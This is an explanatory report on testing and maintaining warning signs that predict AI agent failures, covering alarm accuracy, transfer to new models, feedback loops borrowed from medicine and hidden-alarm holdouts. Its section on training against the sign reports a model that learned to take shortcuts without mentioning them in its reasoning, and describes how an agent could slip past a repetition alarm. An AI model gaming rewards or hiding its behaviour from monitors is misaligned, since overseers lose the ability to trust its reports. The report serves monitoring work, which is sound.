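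Engineers can see a change in the alarm rate without waiting for outcomes, but they can't decide what to do from that change alone. Suppose the triple call, which normally flags 5.75% of runs, starts flagging 12.5%. If the agent now fails in 10% of runs instead of 1%, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the PPV is 64% and the company needs more engineers to answer the alarms. If the agent still fails in 1% of runs but repeats itself in more of the healthy ones, the PPV is 6.4% and the company should probably switch the alarm off. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by checking 50 flagged runs, where they would expect about 32 failures in the first case and 3 in the second.

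### When a new model replaces the old one

A new release changes every case at once. To measure the effect of this change separately from task difficulty, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model. A predictor based only on task difficulty scores 0.5, which is chance level.

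By that stricter measure, failures were harder to predict in stronger models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The rank correlation between capability and predictability was −0.66. The models also differed in other ways, so greater capability may not be the cause. Still, a developer who validated a sign on an earlier model has little reason to assume it works on a new one.

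What a warning sign measures also affects whether it carries over to a new model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tri-Info*, trained failure detectors on a robot-control model called π0 and then applied them to its successor, π0.5. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that read the model's internal activity directly fell to 0.50 on π0.5, including SAFE, which had scored 0.82 on π0. The detector introduced in *Tri-Info* scored 0.90 on π0.5, about the same as when it was trained on that model.

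Their detector tracks how varied the robot's actions are, how well each action predicts the next, and how closely the actions match changes in the robot's surroundings. A separate program must still learn to compress each new model's internal activity, but it needs no examples of failure to do so.

Tests on familiar models would not have identified the best version of the detector. On models it had trained on, the detector scored 0.87 with all eight candidate measurements and 0.88 with the chosen three. In two transfer tests, one to the new model and one from simulation to a real robot, it averaged 0.74 with all eight and 0.87 with the three. These results come from one family of robot models, so they don't show that simpler signs always last longer.

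Refitting a sign to a new agent may not take much data. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) suggests that 16 to 160 labelled runs can be enough for its predictor, which summarizes an agent's behaviour as movements between a small number of states. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.72 when trained on one set of coding runs and tested on another, compared with 0.78 when both sets came from the same source. But some of the performance that carried over may have come from differences in task difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* reports that a reconstruction of the predictor had a within-task AUROC of only 0.507 after one turn. Testing a refitted sign also takes far more than 16 runs, since measuring sensitivity to within ten percentage points requires about 61 failures.

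### Alarms that prevent the failures they predict

Suppose engineers start answering the triple-call alarms, and they prevent half of the 80 failures that the sign flags in 10,000 runs. The 40 rescued runs now end in good repairs, so the records count their alarms as false:

| | Before anyone acts | After engineers prevent 40 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs that fail | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged runs that succeed | 495 | 535 |
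| Unflagged runs that fail | 20 | 20 |
| PPV | 13.9% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.806 |

The sign is as good as before, and the company has 40 fewer faulty repairs. But an engineer who had decided to check alarms only if the PPV was above 10% would now switch the alarm off, and failures would rise from 60 back to 100. If the engineers had prevented all 80 of the failures the sign flagged, the PPV would have been zero.

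*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in medicine, where researchers call such a model a victim of its own success. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Updating the model on these records makes the problem worse, because the new version learns to predict low risk for patients who stayed stable only because doctors treated them.

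### Forecasts that come true because people give up

The opposite happens when people respond to a bad forecast by withdrawing help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. It uses a model to predict who will live longest and treats only those patients. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. These patients now die even sooner, and the model still separates the two groups well.

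Retraining can reinforce a model's mistake. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a patient with failing lungs and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get it and dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model on its own records, and the predicted chance for the next such patient drops to 0%.

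An AI company could make a warning sign look accurate with one line of code. If a program halts every run that contains a triple call and the log records halted runs as failures, all 575 alarms will look correct, for a PPV of 100% and a sensitivity of 97%, although 495 of those runs would have succeeded. Giving flagged runs a smaller computing budget would have a similar but less obvious effect.

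So a change in AUROC after people start using a sign can mean either benefit or harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out which, for a simplified case with two groups of patients and one treatment that either everyone or no one received before. Applied to AI runs, their results are:

| Who got help before | Who gets help now | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runs | Flagged runs | Harm | Benefit |
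| All runs | Flagged runs only | Benefit | Harm |
| All runs | Unflagged runs only | Harm | Benefit |
| No runs | Unflagged runs | Benefit | Harm |

The triple call belongs in the first row. When help works, flagged runs fail less often, so their failure rate moves closer to that of unflagged runs and the AUROC falls. The radiotherapy example belongs in the third row.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start to act on it, their actions have not changed the outcomes. If 13.9% of flagged runs failed before engineers began answering alarms, and 13.9% still fail after a year in which they answered every one, the engineers have prevented no failures, provided the agent and its tasks are the same.

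### Hiding some of the alarms

The most direct remedy is to keep hiding a random share of the alarms. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores. A randomly chosen part of the population gets no treatment guided by the score. This group's records show what happens without the score's influence, so researchers can use them to update the score safely.

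Suppose the company hides 10% of triple-call alarms. In 10,000 runs, it will hide about 58 alarms. About 8 of those 58 runs will fail, so the PPV is again about 14%. Multiplying the 8 by ten gives the 80 failures that the sign would have flagged. Adding the 20 unflagged failures makes 100 in total, which gives the original sensitivity of 80%.

Measuring the PPV to within five percentage points takes about 184 hidden alarms. The company would collect these in 32,000 runs, or just over six days at 5,000 runs a day. About 26 of the 184 runs with hidden alarms would fail. Engineers would have prevented half of these failures if they had seen the alarms, so the test would cause about 13 extra faulty repairs.

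A larger holdout gives a better estimate but leaves more cases without help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen holdout size, total losses for a population of *N* can grow in proportion to N^(2/3). Eight times as many runs would then produce four times the total losses, or half the loss per run. A permanent holdout is easy to justify for a coding agent but much harder to justify in a hospital.

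Recording how people respond to each alarm is a weaker remedy, but it doesn't require hiding any alarms. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If they nearly always do, the model may appear to overestimate risk because the treatment is working. The record can't prove this, because people don't choose at random which alarms to answer.

Another approach, prediction under intervention, estimates each case's outcome with and without a particular treatment. Hospitals ideally do this with data from randomized trials. Otherwise, they have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced doctors' choices. An AI developer can often copy a run and observe both outcomes.

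### When developers train against the sign

A sign also loses its value if training removes it without removing the failure. Google described an accidental case of this in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's approach to the safety of its new model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) has the details. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

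*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who used the frequency of those words as a warning sign would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

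Open discussion became a less sensitive warning sign during the run with a penalty on reasoning. The model openly discussed 88.8% of its shortcuts at the start and only 63.6% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was one small run, and larger models or weaker penalties might behave differently.

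The triple call would be easy to defeat in the same way. If the developer penalizes identical calls during training, the agent may learn to add a space to the third one. It would be just as stuck, but the alarm would not go off. Developers can also defeat the warning sign without training, for example by testing ten versions of the agent and releasing the one with the fewest triple calls.

Engineers can detect whether a sign has lost sensitivity by comparing the alarm rate with the failure rate, as long as they identify failures without relying on the sign. If alarms and faulty repairs both fall by 60%, the agent has probably improved, but if alarms fall that much and faulty repairs don't fall at all, the sign has lost much of its sensitivity. A developer can train against repetition, but then needs a different sign that isn't used in training or in choosing between versions.

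A warning sign that depends on written reasoning could weaken even if nobody trains against it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

A ten-year-old study of pulse and breathing rate is still useful to hospitals because human physiology changes little from one decade to the next, even though treatments, patients and record systems do change, as COVID-19 showed. Patients' bodies also don't adapt to keep an early warning score low, so evidence for a score can accumulate over twenty years. AI companies replace their models within months and can train the next one, deliberately or not, to avoid showing a warning sign, so much of the evidence for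 the sign no longer applies once the model is replaced.

Even in medicine, a randomized trial can take several years, and the model may be out of date by then, as Balcarcel and colleagues note.

AI developers have a large advantage over hospitals because they can easily repeat, replay and randomize runs. A hospital can't admit the same patient ten times to see how often the treatment fails. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* draws on more than 150,000 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task.

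They also replayed recorded runs to compare two ways of spending a fixed computing budget on 250 software tasks. The first method stopped runs that a monitor flagged after five turns, and the second spent the budget on tasks the agent was likely to solve. The first method solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the second, depending on the budget. To do better than the second method, it would have needed a monitor with a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

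Replay showed this without the need for a new agent run. But a recording can't show how an agent would have reacted to a message it never received. To find that out, the developer has to restart a copy of the run.

### When to retest, and when to retire a sign

Balcarcel and colleagues found little guidance on how to update medical models in use, and there is no standard schedule for AI warning signs either. For the triple call, a reasonable one would be:

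| Trigger | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a major change to its instructions or tools | The whole test: reset the threshold, freeze it, score it silently on new runs, then measure again whether the response helps |
| A new kind of task or user | The frozen sign on a sample of the new cases |
| A sudden rise or fall in the alarm rate | A check of random flagged and unflagged runs |
| A change in who or what responds to the alarm | The trial of the response, with some alarms hidden |
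| Training or selection that involved the sign | Sensitivity, using failures identified without the sign |
| Three months without any of these | The hidden alarms and the audit of unflagged runs |

Testing the new model takes about two and a half days at 5,000 runs a day. With the procedure described earlier, the engineer uses 2,000 runs to set the threshold and another 10,000 to score it. Reusing the old threshold would save less than half a day, and it might fail for the same reason that one hospital's threshold doesn't suit another.

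The engineer should also rerun tasks on which the old version failed. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and surrounding software. It found that some specific errors persisted when either one changed, and that related combinations shared more of these errors. Old failures are therefore a good place to start, but they won't include new kinds of failure.

The engineer has to allow for chance when checking the alarm rate. At 5,000 runs a day, the triple call should raise about 288 alarms, and if runs are independent, the count will almost always be between about 240 and 335. A day outside that range is worth investigating. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals need to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly. A company that disables an alarm should keep computing it without alerting anyone, so that it can still test the alarm during the pause.

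The engineer should use hidden alarms to decide whether to retire a sign, because a low PPV among alarms that people answered may mean that their responses prevented failures. Suppose alarms are worth checking only if at least 10% of them are correct. If 10 of 184 hidden alarms come before a faulty repair, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is just below 10%, so with 10 or fewer the engineer can drop the sign with some confidence. With 15, the sign is doubtful, and the engineer should collect more hidden alarms before deciding.

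The engineer should also retire a sign if it no longer predicts failure better than a trivial rule, such as flagging the longest runs, or if the failure it predicts has almost disappeared. If the company replaces the agent so often that each test ends shortly before the next release, the sign may never be in use long enough to justify the testing. And if developers have trained the agent not to show the sign, its absence is no longer evidence that a run is going well, even if the few alarms it still raises are usually right.
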